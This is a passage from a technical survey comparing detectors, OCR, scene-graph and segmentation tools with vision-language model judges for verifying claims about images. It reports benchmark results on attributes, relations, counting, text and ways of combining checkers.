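Karamolegkou and colleagues found the same pattern in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered the characters as much as their test allowed, the median error rate rose by 10.6 to 42.5 points for the VLMs and by 2.5 to 6.1 points for the two traditional readers.

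### Checking a whole document

Checking a VLM's copy of a document with OCR has the same base-rate problem, though it works fairly well on clean printed pages. In the test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini got 0.73% of words wrong on unaltered English pages and Tesseract 0.40%. In 10,000 words, a program that flags every word on which they differ would flag about 73 errors by the VLM and 40 by Tesseract, so roughly two thirds of its flags would be right. On the Uruguayan scans, Qwen 3.6 got about 5% of words wrong and docTR about 25%. In 1,000 words, the program would flag some 50 real errors and nearly 240 words that the VLM had read correctly.

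A looser comparison is more useful on such scans. In lists of people, VLMs added names that were not on the page, one of the worst errors that Gardella and colleagues found. A poor text reader might turn "Martinez" into "Martinex", but the two strings still have a similarity of 0.88, while an invented name usually has no close match in the reader's output. A threshold of about 0.7 could therefore catch many added names even if the reader gets a quarter of the words wrong. It would miss a name replaced by a similar one, and it would also miss a wrong date, since "1974" and "1976" have a similarity of 0.75.

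## Can these tools check attributes, relations and actions?

Finding a bench is easier than establishing that it is green, that a dog is lying to its left or that the man on it is waiting for someone. Detailed descriptions contain many such claims. A tool can test some of them by searching for a longer phrase, such as "green bench", and others by comparing the positions of bounding boxes, but for the rest, such as whether the man is waiting, it has nothing to search for.

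### One true caption among false ones

The standard test for attributes is FG-OVD (fine-grained open-vocabulary detection), from *The devil is in the fine-grained details* (Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues, 2023). It uses photographs in which people have labelled each object's properties, with 29 colours, 14 materials, 8 patterns and 3 degrees of transparency. A language model turns the labels into a caption such as "A light grey stone bench". A program then swaps properties to make false captions, in which the bench is wooden or dark green, for example. The detector receives the true caption and five false ones, and only the highest-scoring caption at each location counts.

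According to *What "Not" to Detect* (2025), a model with no understanding of attributes can reach an average precision (AP) of 0.50 under ordinary scoring. A detector that draws the same box for "grey bench" and "green bench" would confirm both claims if used as a verifier.

The table gives AP, where 100 is perfect. In the first column of scores, the false captions describe other objects. In the other columns, they differ from the true caption by three, two or one property.

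| Detector | Other objects | Three swaps | Two swaps | One swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detic | 69.7 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 11.5 |
| OWL-ViT (large) | 65.1 | 44.0 | 39.3 | 26.5 |
| OWLv2 (large) | 63.2 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 25.4 |
| Grounding DINO | 62.7 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 16.6 |

A detector that drew every box perfectly and then picked one of the six captions at random would score about 17. Grounding DINO scored about the same with imperfect boxes, so its choices were somewhat better than random. Of the tested detectors, Detic was the best at finding rare objects on LVIS but the worst at telling apart captions that differ in one property.

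Colour was the easiest property to check. With two false captions instead of five, OWLv2 scored 53.3 on colour, 36.9 on material, 23.3 on pattern and 12.2 on transparency. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the web captions used to train these detectors often mention colour but rarely mention transparency.

A verifier's job is harder than this in one respect, because it normally queries only the phrase that the VLM wrote. "Green bench" therefore passes whenever its score is above the threshold, even if "brown bench" would score higher. A program could also query "brown bench", "grey bench" and so on, and accept the claim only if "green bench" scores highest. This should work for clear-cut properties but not for distinctions such as "brown" versus "light brown", on which people also disagree. *CASE* (2026), which tests segmentation from example regions, lists subtle or ambiguously labelled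 colours and materials among the cases that remain hard.

### Why the adjective gets lost

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DSAA*, tested Grounding DINO on a photograph of a black dog. It confidently returned the dog for the query "green dog", but returned nothing for "green object". The model can tell green from black, but the strong match with "dog" hides the mismatch in colour. Part of the loss occurs in the text encoder, before the image is involved. There, prompts that differed only in an attribute were 0.23 apart in cosine distance when the noun was neutral, such as "object" or "thing", but only 0.13 apart when it was specific, such as "dog" or "chair".

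Word-by-word scoring adds to the problem. If "green" scores 0.1 and "dog" scores 0.9, their average of 0.5 is well above a threshold of 0.35.

An extra detail in a query can also make the detector box the detail instead of the whole object. In *GUIDED*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) changed a query from "a dog" to "a dog with a head", and the detector's box shrank to the head. A verifier that compares box positions would then have the wrong box.

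Detectors do even worse with long descriptions. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts*, wrote one detailed caption for each of 598 types of car and 121 retail products. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Grounding DINO scored 0.22 on a version of FG-OVD and about 0.001 on both new sets. The three detectors tested matched single words instead of whole captions. On photographs of products, the word "text" led to small boxes around the print on the packets. In one street photograph, the detector ViLD drew 598 boxes around the same car wheel, one for each caption. A program that passes a VLM's whole sentence to a detector will probably have the same problem.

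### Detectors that learned attributes

Since 2025, several teams have raised FG-OVD scores a great deal by training on captions with swapped properties.

| Detector | One swap | Average of all eight subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 17.0 | 33.5 |
| Grounding DINO with GUIDED | 35.1 | 45.9 |
| Grounding DINO with DSAA | 38.5 | 54.0 |
| SL-Ground after training on FG-OVD | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| LaMI-DETR | 29.2 | 43.2 |
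| LaMI-DETR with GUIDED | 57.5 | 66.4 |

DSAA leaves the detector unchanged. A language model picks out the attribute words in the query. A small trained module then places strengthened copies of them at the front of the query, and a second module gives these words more weight in the first layers of the text encoder. The language model adds about 40 milliseconds to the detector's 350.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) blame the word-by-word scoring. Their detector, *SL-Ground*, turns each description into a single vector and scores boxes against that. On photographs of 189 car models, where names such as "BMW X3 SUV" and "BMW X5 SUV" share most of their words, scoring this way instead of word by word raised AP from 14.5 to 70.6 with the same choice of training examples. This result conflicts with the argument behind Ref-YOLO-World that one vector per phrase loses the separate words. Neither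 the single-vector scoring nor the training was enough by itself. Before training on FG-OVD, SL-Ground averaged 18.0, well below Grounding DINO's 33.5, and the same kind of training raised Grounding DINO only to 34.0.

These figures probably overstate how well the detectors would work as verifiers. The training and test captions come from the same benchmark and use the same lists of colours and materials, whereas a VLM may call a coat "threadbare" or a window "grimy". Specialised training can also worsen ordinary detection. After SL-Ground learned the car models, its AP on COCO fell from 48.8 to 30.5. DSAA avoids this by using the original detector when a query contains no attribute words.

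Carion and colleagues state that the short phrases SAM 3 accepts can hold only one or two attributes. *SAM3-I* (2025) describes how, when a VLM breaks up longer requests for SAM 3, a VLM also checks and filters the masks, often over several rounds. A VLM then again makes the final decision about the attribute.

### Finding the object first and checking the crop

Since detectors are better with plain nouns, a program can split the work. It queries "dog", cuts out the box, and has another model decide whether the crop shows a small brown dog. GUIDED follows this plan:

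1. A language model splits the description into a noun and its attributes.
2. The detector searches mainly for the noun.
3. CLIP compares the image features inside each box with the full description and its rivals.
4. The program combines the two scores as s = d^0.6 · c^0.4, where d is the detector's score and c is CLIP's.

With LaMI-DETR as the detector, searching for the noun instead of the full description raised the FG-OVD average from 57.0 to 66.4. Scores also varied with the classifier. Without extra training, CLIP reached 46.9, and LLaVA-1.6, prompted to answer yes or no about each crop, reached 51.2. A version of CLIP with one small trained layer reached 60.8. LLaVA took 34.7 seconds per image, while both versions of CLIP took 0.2.

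The combined score is better suited to search than to deciding whether a claim is true. If the detector finds a dog with a score of 0.9 and CLIP gives "brown" only 0.1, the combined score is 0.37, which would pass a threshold of 0.35. A verifier should therefore set separate thresholds for the object and the attribute.

*CutPaste&Find* (2025) compares the crop with pictures instead. For the claim "black hat", it retrieves crops of black hats from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, attributes and relations, and measures how similar they are to the crop. Even a correct match rarely scores near 1, so the program divides the similarity by the highest similarity between any two of the retrieved crops. If the crop scores 0.72 and the highest similarity between two retrieved black hats is 0.80, the adjusted score is 0.90. The weakness is that a dark blue hat can also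 score highly, because it looks a lot like a black one.

Cropping brings its own errors. A box around a black dog on a red rug includes a lot of red, which a mask would leave out. A box can also miss the relevant detail, and Li, Liang and colleagues expect GUIDED to do worse in such cases. A crop of a distant object may contain too few pixels to show its material. And if a photograph shows a green bench and a brown one, the claim "the bench is green" passes even if the VLM meant the brown one.

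### What box geometry can settle

Some relations need no extra model. Patil and colleagues compute them from Grounding DINO's boxes, with x and y for the centre of each box as a share of the image's width and height, and y counted from the top:

left of: x₁ < x₂ − 0.08

above: y₁ < y₂ − 0.08

on or inside: box 1 lies within box 2, give or take 5%

In one photograph, a VLM placed a car to the left of a fire hydrant. The car's centre lay to the right, and the system corrected the answer. GenEval, a benchmark for image generators, uses a similar rule. Other relations depend on things that a flat rectangle does not record:

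| Claim | What the boxes show | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The car is left of the hydrant | The order of the two centres | The order of the two centres |
| The cup is on the table | One box inside the other, or partly above it | Whether the table supports the cup |
| The dog is behind the bench | Two overlapping boxes | Distance from the camera |
| The woman is holding an umbrella | Two overlapping boxes | Contact between hand and handle |
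| The ball is to the dog's left | The order of the two centres | Which way the dog is facing |

The rule for "on" misses a cup on a table seen from the side, because the cup rises above the table's box. It wrongly accepts a cup on the floor under the table, because that cup's box lies inside the table's. To check a claim about the dog's left, a program would have to know which way the dog is facing, because the left side of a dog that faces the camera is on the right of the picture.

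Patil and colleagues tell their corrector to ignore geometry for claims containing "in front of" or "behind", and not to overrule claims containing "on" or "under" based on geometry alone. Even on MME's position questions, which are about left and right, their system answered both questions about an image correctly for only 60.0% of images.

### A man riding a horse

"A man riding a horse" and "a horse riding a man" name the same two objects, so a detector that searches for "man" and "horse" returns the same boxes for both sentences and confirms both. A rule that the rider's box must be higher would separate the two sentences, but it would also accept a man standing on the far side of a horse with his head and shoulders above its back.

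Passing the whole phrase to the detector helps only a little. *How to Evaluate the Generalization of Detection?* (2023) introduced OVDEval, which includes relation queries whose false versions keep both objects and change the verb. *Re-Aligning Language to Visual Objects with an Agentic Workflow* (2025) reports scores on these queries of 33.2 AP for GLIP, 41.9 for the paper's own detector and 51.8 for OmDet, an older detector. OmDet had an advantage because the test images came from a dataset of people interacting with objects that was also part of its training data.

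### Models that predict relations

A scene-graph model, such as RelTR, which Patil and colleagues use, is a more direct tool because (man, riding, horse) and (horse, riding, man) are different triples. RelTR learned 50 kinds of relation from about 108,000 Visual Genome photographs and takes about 0.3 seconds per image. It receives only the image, so the VLM's sentence can't influence it.

A matching triple supports a claim, but a missing one is only weak evidence against it, because RelTR may have overlooked the relation or the relation may not be among the 50 it can detect. Patil and colleagues therefore instruct their corrector to treat the list of triples as incomplete. A different triple for the same pair doesn't necessarily contradict the claim either, since a man can be both "on" a horse and "riding" it.

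Scene-graph models also tend to predict what is usual. *CAGE-SGG* (2026) argues that a model may output a relation because it is frequent in language or training data, even if the image gives weak evidence for it or contradicts it. The paper proposes testing for this by removing or disturbing the visual evidence for the relation. If the prediction stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the image. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026) describes a related fault, in which models add spurious relations to increase their coverage. Both faults are bad in a verifier. If a VLM writes "riding" about a man standing beside a horse, it has probably also predicted the usual relation, and the scene-graph model could then confirm the mistake.

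Few systems use such models to check VLMs. Patil and colleagues say no earlier system for correcting finished responses had done so. CutPaste&Find builds a scene graph from the VLM's sentence, not from the image. It then asks BLIP-2 a question such as "Is the man riding the horse?", reads the probability of "yes", and compares the picture with stored pictures of the same relation.

On R-Bench, a set of yes/no questions about relations, CutPaste&Find was right 79.0% of the time for questions about the whole image and 72.3% for questions about particular marked objects. Woodpecker was right 55.0% and 56.7% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The published scores are consistent with a test of 150 true and 150 false relations for each type of question. If "yes" counts as the positive answer, as in POPE, CutPaste&Find accepted 30% of the false relations about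 whole images and 45% of those about marked objects, but rejected only 11% to 12% of the true ones, so most of its errors let hallucinations through.

Human-object interaction models are related but narrower, returning a person, an object and a verb that connects them, such as "hold" or "ride". They seem well suited to checking claims about what people are doing, but there is little sign that anyone uses them for this yet.

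### Actions, states and intentions

An action has no bounding box separate from the objects involved, and a query for "a sleeping dog" has the same problem as a query for "a green dog". Some states are visible in a single image, such as a lit candle or an open umbrella, and a crop classifier can check them as it does colours. Others depend on what happened before or after the photo was taken. For example, a photo of a hand on a half-open door doesn't show whether the person is opening or closing it.

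*Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a VLM description that makes three claims about an audience: they are seated, their attention is directed towards the priest, and this indicates their engagement with the event. A crop classifier could check whether they are seated. Checking the direction of their attention would need a model that estimates where people are looking. Their engagement is an inference about their minds, and it may be wrong for some of them.

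Tools can still refute such claims. "A man is feeding a horse" requires a man and a horse, so if a reliable detector finds no horse, the claim is false. Finding both shows only that the claim is possible. A checker that reports "supported" whenever all the named objects are present would accept every invented action between real objects.

### Grounding a whole description

Guo and colleagues' VBackChecker is the most serious attempt to get around these limits with a visual tool. It takes a whole descriptive sentence, including attributes and relations, and tries to mark the pixels the sentence describes. If it can't, it returns a refusal with a reason. When asked to segment two signs, "one near the fence and one under the tree", it returned a refusal explaining that the second sign is near the tree, not under it.

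The system joins a language model that accepts images (a version of LLaVA with 7 billion parameters) to the mask decoder of the original SAM. For each sentence, the language model outputs a special marker meaning either "segment" or "reject". If the marker is "segment", the decoder uses the language model's internal vector for it to draw the mask. If it is "reject", the language model goes on to write an explanation.

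Earlier grounding models mostly learned from short queries about things that are there. One of them, GSVA, could refuse queries for absent objects, but when the query described a "person in white" it accepted a person in black near a white wall. Guo and colleagues therefore built a training set, R-Instruct, in four steps:

1. Detection and segmentation models propose objects in photographs.
2. A large VLM, Qwen2-VL-72B, writes a detailed caption for each object.
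3. CLIP keeps a caption only if it fits the object better than the background and scores at least 0.5. A further filter removes near-duplicates.
4. Qwen2-VL rewrites each caption with a plausible error and notes what the error is. A red and white packet of sunflower seeds becomes blue and white.

A second set contains captions of whole scenes, written by Claude 3.5, with errors added in the same way but no masks. In total there are 300,000 correct descriptions and 500,000 false ones, from 30,000 images. During training, the two markers count for more than ordinary words:

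loss = −Σ αᵢ · log P(word i, given the words before it)

where αᵢ is 1 for ordinary words and a larger number λ for the markers. A separate loss measures the quality of the masks.

The false descriptions did most of the work. Without R-Instruct, the model rejected only 2.3% of hallucinated descriptions. With it, the figure was 64.1%.

### What R2-HalBench measured

To test the system on real errors, Guo and colleagues collected 3,000 descriptions of objects from 18 VLMs, averaging 16 words. Three people checked each one against the image, and the majority decided. About half contain a hallucination, which concerns the object itself in 61.2% of cases, an attribute in 24.0% and a relation in 14.8%.

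The table shows the percentage of descriptions each checker rejected. FaithScore uses a language model to split a response into small statements and asks a VLM about each one.

| Checker | Accuracy | Correct descriptions rejected | Object errors rejected | Attribute errors rejected | Relation errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBackChecker | 62.5 | 39.1 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 63.9 | 6.1 | 37.5 | 23.9 | 18.6 |
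| GPT-4o, with explanation | 68.3 | 18.4 | 61.6 | 43.2 | 39.2 |
| FaithScore | 59.3 | 55.4 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 71.5 |
| GSVA, 7 billion parameters | 49.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

None of these checkers is good, since guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Guo and colleagues say VBackChecker rivals GPT-4o, but this is true only when GPT-4o answers without an explanation.

VBackChecker catches 64.9% of wrong relations and GPT-4o catches 39.2%, but VBackChecker also rejects many more correct descriptions. A checker that rejected 39% of descriptions at random would catch about 39% of the wrong relations, so a fairer measure is the share of wrong descriptions rejected minus the share of correct ones rejected. For relations, this gap is 26 points for VBackChecker and 21 for GPT-4o with an explanation, but the difference could be chance because it rests on only about 220 descriptions. The two are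 about level on attributes, at 24 and 25 points, and GPT-4o is far ahead on objects, with 43 points against 25.

VBackChecker's false rejections would be a serious problem in use. If 100 of 1,000 descriptions contained an error, it would reject 64 of those and 352 correct descriptions, so only 15% of its rejections would be right.

VBackChecker also caught artificially inserted errors more often than real ones. It rejected 75.3% of the false descriptions in a held-out part of its own training set, but only 64.1% of the hallucinated ones in R2-HalBench. The errors inserted using Qwen2-VL are probably more clear-cut than those a VLM makes when it misinterprets an image.

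### A tool or a judge?

In VBackChecker, a language model gives the verdict by outputting one of two markers, much as a model judge outputs "yes" or "no". The tool resembles a segmentation model because it takes a phrase and returns a mask or a refusal, but the mask decoder runs only after the language model has given its verdict, so a poor mask can't change it. A detector's verdict, by contrast, is based on the score of the box.

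The masks have some value. When Guo and colleagues trained the system without the mask loss, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 57.3%, because the model rejected two thirds of the correct descriptions. Learning to produce masks evidently helped it judge whether a description fits. A person can also look at a mask and see that it covers the wrong sign. Looking at the mask helps less with relations, because a mask of "the man riding the horse" covers the man whether he is riding the horse or leading it. A refusal comes with a written reason instead of a mask, and that reason could be a hallucination.

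VBackChecker is therefore a model judge that also points to parts of the image. It lacks much of the independence that made detectors attractive as verifiers, and one result suggests that this matters. Its accuracy was lowest, at 46.2%, on descriptions from LLaVA-1.5, a close relative of the model inside it, and it caught only 31.8% of the hallucinated ones. Its accuracy on descriptions from the newer LLaVA-OneVision models was between 59.7% and 68.4%, so sharing the LLaVA name does not by itself predict low accuracy.

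## Are the tools more reliable than a vision-language model acting as judge?

A VLM judge can share the faults of the VLM it checks, as VBackChecker's poor results on LLaVA-1.5 suggested. Detectors and text readers are trained on different data and for a different goal, so their errors should overlap less with the VLM's.

Tools also return the same verdict when a program runs them twice, which model judges often don't. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview twice with the same settings on the same checklist questions. Agreement with human annotators fell from a Cohen's κ of 0.82 in the first run to 0.74 in the second. This measure corrects for chance:

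κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of cases on which two raters agree and c is the share expected if each gave the same mix of answers at random. A κ of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge matched people on more than 91% of the questions in both runs, so most single answers were stable.

The judge's great advantage is that it takes in a whole sentence and its context, so it doesn't need a geometric rule for a word like "under". GenEval, which scores image generators with a detector and fixed rules, would probably fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the boxes around the two objects overlap too much (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *GenEval 2*).

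### What tools added to a judge in 2024

UniHD, the checker by Chen and colleagues, was an early test of how much tools help. Depending on the claim, GPT-4V or Gemini uses Grounding DINO, a text reader, a web search or its own answers, then makes the final decision.

The test set, MHaluBench, has 620 examples: 200 image descriptions, 200 answers to questions about images, and 220 pictures made by DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. The descriptions and answers came from mPLUG, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. ChatGPT split each description, each answer and the prompt used to generate each picture into claims, and three annotators labelled every claim. Chen and colleagues compared UniHD with the same VLM judging alone, given either a plain prompt or one with two worked examples. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated claims and for correct claims.

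| Judge | Material checked | Plain prompt | Two worked examples | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Descriptions and answers | 74.97 | 79.08 | 81.63 |
| GPT-4V | Generated pictures | 75.45 | 80.67 | 85.82 |
| Gemini | Descriptions and answers | 62.28 | 74.74 | 77.39 |
| Gemini | Generated pictures | 52.99 | 71.58 | 75.38 |

The tools helped in every row, but by only 2.5 to 5 points. Adding two examples to the prompt gained between 4 and 19.

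For descriptions and answers, GPT-4V rejected 85.3% of the hallucinated claims with tools and 80.0% without them. It also wrongly rejected 22.3% of the correct claims with tools and 21.7% without them. More than half of the claims in this part of MHaluBench were hallucinated, so a rejection was more likely to be right than it usually would be. If only 100 of 1,000 claims were false, about 30% of the rejections would be right with the tools and 29% without them.

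The gains were largest for text in images and for outside facts, where a text reader or a web search supplied information that GPT-4V lacked. They were minimal for attributes, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because attributes had no specialised tool. GPT-4V checked them by answering its own questions.

They also describe two kinds of failure. In one, a tool returned wrong or useless evidence, which led GPT-4V to the wrong verdict. In the other, the evidence was correct, but GPT-4V didn't change its original answer. Fixing both is hard because an instruction to rely more on the tools would prevent the second failure but make the first more common. The second failure still occurred after GPT-4V, as when the corrector in RelCheck received the right positions but didn't apply them.

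### Checking answers with a program

A program can also compare a response with a structured record of the image, so no model has to give an overall verdict. In *Trust but Verify* (2025), Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues used this approach for PROVE, a benchmark they built from 5,000 photographs with very detailed human-written captions.

1. A language model turned each caption into a scene graph, here a list of entries such as (puppy, count, 4) or (puppy, breed, labradoodle). The average graph has about 41 entries.
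2. GPT-4o wrote 10 to 15 questions and answers per image, each with a short Python program that looks up the answer in the graph.
3. The team ran every program and dropped the question if the program failed (18.3%) or returned a different answer (9.8%). Further filters removed about half of the rest and left 10,600 questions.

When a VLM answers one of these questions, a small language model converts the answer into the same kind of entries, and a program computes two scores:

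helpfulness = share of the correct answer's entries that the response contains

truthfulness = share of the response's entries that the graph or Grounding DINO supports

The first score leaves out anything already stated in the question. In both, a match counts if it exceeds 0.75.

People also rated answers from four VLMs. The table shows how closely each method's scores followed theirs, as a correlation where 1 is perfect.

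| Method | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B as judge | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Prometheus 2 as judge | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| PROVE | 0.81 | 0.57 |

This result is little evidence about judges that can see the image, because LLaMA 3.1 and Prometheus 2 take only text. Prabhu and colleagues criticize judges that rely on a written description. In their example, a VLM correctly answers that there are four labradoodle puppies, but a judge whose only context is "four puppies placed on a light blue rug" gives it one point out of five because the description doesn't mention the breed. A better judge with the same description would still have to guess the breed.

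The detector Grounding DINO raised PROVE's correlation with human judgments from 0.39 to 0.57. With it, PROVE overestimated truthfulness by 11%. Without it, PROVE underestimated truthfulness by 15%, since even a long caption leaves things out. Replacing Grounding DINO with OFA, a model that judges whether a statement follows from an image, gave a correlation of 0.45. The detector therefore did slightly better than a model judge, although OFA is much weaker than current VLMs.

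### A detector pipeline against eight judges

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of current systems, using generated pictures. Its prompts require some things and forbid others, such as "a non-wooden bench". Three people labelled each of 600 pictures by answering a yes/no question about every object and every statement in the prompt. A picture passed only if everything in it was right, and people passed 34.3% of them.

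The tool side is a chain of four models. RF-DETR finds the objects from COCO's fixed list of categories, and SAM 2 refines their masks. SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text, compares the masked object with a list of colours or materials. Depth-Anything V2 estimates how near each surface is, which makes "in front of" testable in a way that boxes alone don't allow. The program accepts a depth relation only if

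|d₁ − d₂| / D ≥ 0.05 + 0.10 · g / R

where d₁ and d₂ are the estimated nearness of the two objects' facing surfaces, D is the range of nearness values in the picture, g is the gap between the objects and R is their average radius. Objects that are far apart therefore need a larger difference in depth.

The judges were eight open-weight VLMs, and each answered the same questions as the annotators. The table shows the pipeline and the three judges closest to it.

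| Evaluator | Bad pictures passed (of 394) | Good pictures failed (of 206) | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector pipeline | 46 | 31 | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32 | 37 | 0.743 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 45 | 0.697 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38 | 44 | 0.695 |

The pipeline performed about as well as the best judge, which got only eight more pictures right. Both agreed with the majority of the three annotators more closely than one annotator agreed with the other two (0.656). That comparison favours the pipeline and the judge, because a majority vote of three annotators is more stable than a majority vote of two.

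Despite the tie, the pipeline missed more false affirmative statements than Qwen3-VL-32B when the pictures were broken down into single statements. On the 2,249 affirmative statements, such as "there is a bench" or "the cup is red", both evaluators accepted about 96% of the true ones, but Qwen3-VL-32B rejected 81.4% of the false ones and the pipeline only 65.5%. One likely cause is the pipeline's very low threshold of 0.03 for deciding that an object is present. These results are the closest match to checking a VLM's description, which consists mostly of affirmative claims.

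Tuning also helped the tools. Elfatairy and colleagues fitted the pipeline's cut-off values on 140 of the same 600 pictures. On those 140, κ was 0.732 with the fitted values and 0.564 with the earlier ones, a bigger gain than they got from replacing an older detector with RF-DETR. They did no such fitting for the judges.

The judges' weakness was their sensitivity to how a question was worded. When Elfatairy and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-32B about the whole prompt at once, κ dropped from 0.743 to 0.482. When they asked "Is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "Is the bench wooden?", κ dropped to 0.665. The answer should flip between these two forms, but Qwen3-VL-32B's flipped only 77.5% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's only 40.7%. The pipeline avoids this problem because a program looks up fixed category names. An open-vocabulary detector that searches for whatever noun a VLM wrote would still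 be sensitive to wording, as Thakur and Singhal's results on synonyms showed.

Negated claims also pass too easily in the pipeline. If the depth difference between two objects is too small to decide which is in front, the program finds no relation, so "the horse is not in front of the bench" passes by default. 55.5% of the accepted negative statements about depth passed this way.

### Both kinds of checker age

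A tool that agrees with people when it is released may agree less on images from newer generators. GenEval uses a detector trained on COCO photographs, and at release its verdicts matched people's on 83% of images. Kamath and colleagues later collected over 23,000 new human judgments on images from eight generators. GenEval's score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 2.4 points above the human score. Its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 75.4, compared with 93.1 from people, so the detector must have been failing many correct images. In one example, it mistook a newer generator's dining table for a bench.

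Model judges drifted as well. When Kamath and colleagues asked three successive versions of Qwen's VLM whether a picture showed the whole prompt, each agreed less with people on pictures from generators released after it. Separate questions about each object, attribute and relation reduced the decline. They combine the answers as

score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

where pᵢ is the judge's probability for the right answer to question i, so one failed element pulls the whole score down. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, a random correct picture scored above a random incorrect one 94.5% of the time, against 92.4% for a single question about the whole prompt. The judge was still stricter than people about verbs such as "chasing".

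### Presence, counts and text in photographs

No test seems to evaluate both a current open-vocabulary detector and a current VLM on the same photographs for object presence, counting and text together, so the comparison has to rely on separate results.

A good VLM is probably now better than the older detectors at judging whether an object is present. In Patil and colleagues' rebuild of Woodpecker, Grounding DINO gets about 85% of POPE right when present and absent objects count equally. Qwen3-VL 8B alone reached 87.4% in Mao and colleagues' tests. In *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) trained a small network to decide whether a described object was in the picture, using both Grounding DINO's features for the best-matching region and the internal state of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The network relied mainly on the VLM's state, and the VLM's plain yes or no was better than the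 network on every public test with absent objects, including POPE.

That experiment somewhat understates how well detectors can do, because Grounding DINO searched for a fixed list of 80 COCO categories instead of the object in question. But it shows how much a detector's training vocabulary can matter. On pictures with mostly unfamiliar categories, the networks that picked a region from the detector's list found the right object 19% to 28% of the time. Qwen's VLM, which wrote the coordinates itself, found it about 80% of the time.

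SAM 3 is a stronger tool than Grounding DINO, and Kestrel's gain from using it on POPE suggests that a good segmentation model still helps a modern VLM.

Neither detectors nor vision-language models are clearly more reliable at counting. Woodpecker's detector helped early VLMs to count but made InternVL3.5 worse at it. To avoid counting one object twice, Elfatairy and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 for counting instead of the 0.03 they use for presence. They also exempt skis from the check for surplus objects, because the detector often returns several boxes for one pair.

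Dedicated tools have their clearest advantage over vision-language models on printed text, where Baidu's small reader beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash, acting as judge, ranked 500 generated images much as people did (rank correlation 0.87), but agreed with them less where exact lettering mattered.

Judges do well on mixed checklists about generated images. *TRACE-Bench* (2026) found that four judges, from Gemini-2.5-Pro to GPT-5.4, matched people on 85.4% to 88.4% of decisions. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.4 both reached about 85%, and Qwen3-VL-32B reached 80%. Qwen3-VL-32B tied with the detector pipeline in NegT2IBench, so the best commercial judges would probably have beaten that pipeline.

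### Do a tool and a judge make the same mistakes?

A second checker is most useful when it fails on different claims from the first, but model judges share many of their errors. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), the default judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). Three VLM judges agreed with each other on more than 96% of the same questions. If two judges were each wrong on 4.7% of questions independently, they would agree on only about 91%. Agreement above 96% means that more than half of each judge's errors are shared, assuming that all three are equally accurate. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human answers, which would also raise agreement between the judges.

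Asking the same model twice adds even less. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) tried to detect when a VLM had boxed the wrong object. A second pass on a shifted image improved its results by only 0.012, and a second sampled answer worsened them by 0.014.

The evidence on whether a tool and a judge make the same mistakes is indirect. In NegT2IBench the pipeline was wrong on 77 pictures and Qwen3-VL-32B on 69. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about nine pictures. The totals don't show how many errors they shared, but the results by type of claim suggest that their strengths differ. The table shows how closely each one's ranking of 100 pictures per type matched people's rankings (Kendall's τ, where 100 is perfect agreement).

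| Type of claim | Detector pipeline | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 75.2 | 83.2 |
| Material | 78.5 | 69.7 |
| Bigger, smaller, taller, shorter | 72.3 | 57.3 |
| Near or far | 60.0 | 53.2 |
| Left, right, above, below | 65.3 | 61.7 |
| In front of or behind | 54.4 | 63.7 |

With so few pictures per type, the margin of error is about ±13 points, so only the largest gap is likely to be real. It makes sense that a program that measures areas does better at comparing sizes.

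The two kinds of checker are unlikely to be fully independent, though. Both have trouble with objects that are tiny or half hidden, and with words that people use differently. The background can mislead both, as with the teddy bear in the snow. Independence also depends on the design. When UniHD sends a question about colour back to GPT-4V, the same model gives both the first and second opinions.

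### Ways of combining the verdicts

The simplest way to combine checkers is a vote. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) combines several fine-tuned VLMs by majority vote on each character of a response, and TRACE-Bench found that an ensemble of judges agreed with people better than single judges did. With one tool and one judge, a system can reject a claim when either one rejects it or only when both do. The table applies NegT2IBench's error rates for affirmative statements to 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, assuming that the errors are independent.

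| Rule | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline alone | 66 | 40 | 62% |
| Judge alone | 81 | 39 | 68% |
| Reject if either rejects | 94 | 77 | 55% |
| Reject only if both reject | 53 | 2 | 97% |

Rejecting a claim only when both the pipeline and the judge reject it almost eliminates false rejections but lets nearly half of the false claims through. The 97% share depends heavily on the two making errors independently. If the pipeline also rejected half of the true claims that the judge wrongly rejects, the share would fall to about 73%.

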